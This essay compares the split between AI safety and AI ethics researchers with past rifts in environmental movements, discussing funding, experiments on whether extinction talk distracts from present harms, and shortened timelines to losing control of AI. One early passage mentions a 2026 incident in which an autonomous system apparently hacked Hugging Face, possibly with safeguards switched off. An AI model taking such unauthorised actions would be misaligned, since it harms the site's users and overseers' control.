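The Sierra Club and the residents of Ponca City could disagree about who should deal with the orange sludge in people's basements, but not about whether it existed. The two AI communities disagree about whether machines that nobody can control are possible in the foreseeable future. Climate campaigners agreed that warming was dangerous, and the failure to cut emissions helped to change minds about adaptation. A complete loss of control over AI would show that such machines are possible, but too late for anyone to benefit from knowing it.

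Less drastic evidence has begun to appear. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, describes the reaction to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many people took the incident as a warning about what autonomous AI systems can do.

The hack was a present harm, and it also bears on safety researchers' fear of dangerous autonomous systems, so researchers from either community could reasonably study it. That supports *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which argues against a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms. But shared evidence may not produce agreement. After the initial shock, some people played the hack down as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

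Another difference is that many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they fear. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the situation to one in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. The conservation groups of 1990 took money from Exxon but did not run it. Bristow and colleagues explain how talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting staff and investors, and encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit this, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could do so without changing their minds about the risk.

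Ethics researchers have worked for AI companies too, including Google. The companies' power matters more for finding a remedy than for judging which side is less compromised by industry ties. In 1990 the Sierra Club's board could answer its critics by starting an environmental justice programme. A safety charity can share grants and jobs with ethics researchers, but it can't withdraw a software company's hiring tool, so the two communities could reconcile and most of the harm would remain.

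It is also unclear which side is mainstream. Nobody disputed in 1990 that the Sierra Club had more money than a community group in Albuquerque. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, describes the safety community as well funded and well connected, while some safety advocates dispute that there is an imbalance. The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of status, because a community can have richer donors but fewer university posts. The exclusion explanation implies that the more powerful side should share its power, which is little help when neither side accepts that it is the more powerful one.

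AI researchers may also have less time to repair their split. Conservation and environmental justice groups took 29 years to get from the 1990 letters to a joint climate platform. Häggström notes that as late as 2021, estimates of the time until AI can challenge human control were usually measured in decades, but by 2024 they were often under ten years. If the newer estimates are even roughly right, recruiting a more varied generation of researchers and waiting for them to become leaders would take too long. Ethics researchers who reject these estimates have less reason to hurry, so the two sides may disagree about how urgent a repair is.

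Zald and McCarthy expect threatened groups to cooperate, so a common enemy might bring the safety and ethics communities together sooner. Häggström thinks they should treat AI accelerationists as that enemy, because accelerationists oppose the caution that both communities want. But in a public debate in June 2023 about whether AI threatens human existence, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, argued together against two safety advocates. Ethics researchers can agree with accelerationists about extinction and with safety researchers about regulation, so which group they side with depends on the issue.

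### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harm?

One part of the distraction argument can be judged on direct evidence rather than by analogy with climate adaptation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

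Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could have been chance, in the third. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

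In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 points lower to about 0.40 points higher, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. However, the third experiment included only Americans, while half of the people in the second were British.

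*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this research that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post is probably right about the public's concern, at least just after people have read the news. But the ethics researchers' complaint is largely about money and official attention, which the experiments did not measure. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities, and a minister has only so many hours.

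In a study that Häggström cites, Grunewald examined several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that they had clearly grown by the end of the year. But GPT-4 also came out that spring and drew attention to everything about AI, so attention and resources for ethics might have grown even faster without the letters.

Safety campaigners may have more reason to worry that present harms will displace their cause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction did worst in every demographic group. Safety campaigners therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, but not necessarily about the discrimination that many ethics researchers study. A campaign about children and chatbots could succeed and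 still leave both communities feeling ignored.

### Six cases chosen in hindsight

People who look for lessons about rifts study movements that had famous ones. This makes it hard to tell what causes a rift, because the same conditions may be just as common in movements that didn't split. Suppose all six movements had mostly white leaders when they split. That would be little evidence that the leaders' race contributed to the splits if most reform movements of the time had mostly white leaders and didn't split. Testing the explanation would require a list of movements chosen without knowing which ones had split.

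Six cases are also too few to test four explanations. If each explanation is either present or absent in a case, there are 16 possible combinations, so six cases leave at least ten untested. The cases also overlap. For example, the Indigenous Environmental Network links the environmental and climate rifts, so those two cases are not fully independent evidence.

Knowing how a split turned out can also influence how people classify it. The Albuquerque letter contains complaints about land and demands about staff. A historian who knows that the groups kept disagreeing after they had hired more people of color will tend to emphasise the land, while one writing in 1991 might have emphasised the staff. Whether a split counts as repaired also depends on what repair means. The 2004 March for Women's Lives counts as a success if repair means shared leadership for a day, but perhaps not if it means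 shared budgets.

Hatz reports similar doubts among people who study the nuclear precedent. They point out that nobody can rerun history with one decision changed and that the surviving records may be biased. She adds that AI may develop faster than researchers can study it, so the most relevant comparison could change before they finish.

### Conflicting advice from the same history

Some writers think AI researchers learn too little from other movements. *Governing the Unprecedented*, by a climate governance specialist, criticizes people for acting as if they had never faced a complex global risk before. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes the climate movement's persistence as encouraging. It notes that the first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. These steps came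 18 years apart, which is a less encouraging timetable for AI.

More specific advice can conflict even when it comes from the same movement. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* blames American environmentalists for allying too closely with the Democratic Party and taking positions on unrelated issues. It recommends that AI safety attract many kinds of people but keep its demands narrow. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives nearly the opposite advice on what to discuss. It argues that climate campaigners focused too long on technical targets and frightening predictions, and that they won people over by talking about everyday life. It recommends that safety advocates focus more on jobs and children.

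A campaign could try to do both by describing extinction in everyday terms, but people who join because they fear for their jobs will eventually ask for job protections. It is hard to tell from environmental history which advice is better. AI Impacts acknowledges that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks also made the issue partisan, and warns against relying too heavily on a single case. The climate essay acknowledges its limits too. Billions of people produce emissions, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, which may make AI easier to control. But it is harder to argue for restraint in AI because AI, unlike fossil fuels, has been promoted as a way to cure cancer.

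Chen uses history to argue against uniting, at least under the name of "safety". He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of President Truman's civil rights policy, which promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". In her view, this made lawful violence by the police seem legitimate and turned reformers' attention to whether officials had followed correct procedures. Chen fears that "safe AI" could similarly turn objections to surveillance and the exploitation of workers into a routine of audits and reports.

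His analogy needs the same scrutiny as the others, since an AI audit is very different from a police force. But it fits what happened to environmental justice under President Clinton, whose executive order made agencies study the harm to poor and minority communities without limiting how much harm they could approve. AI ethics researchers who join a coalition for safety could avoid that result by insisting that some systems be banned, although they would then have to persuade safety researchers to agree on which ones.
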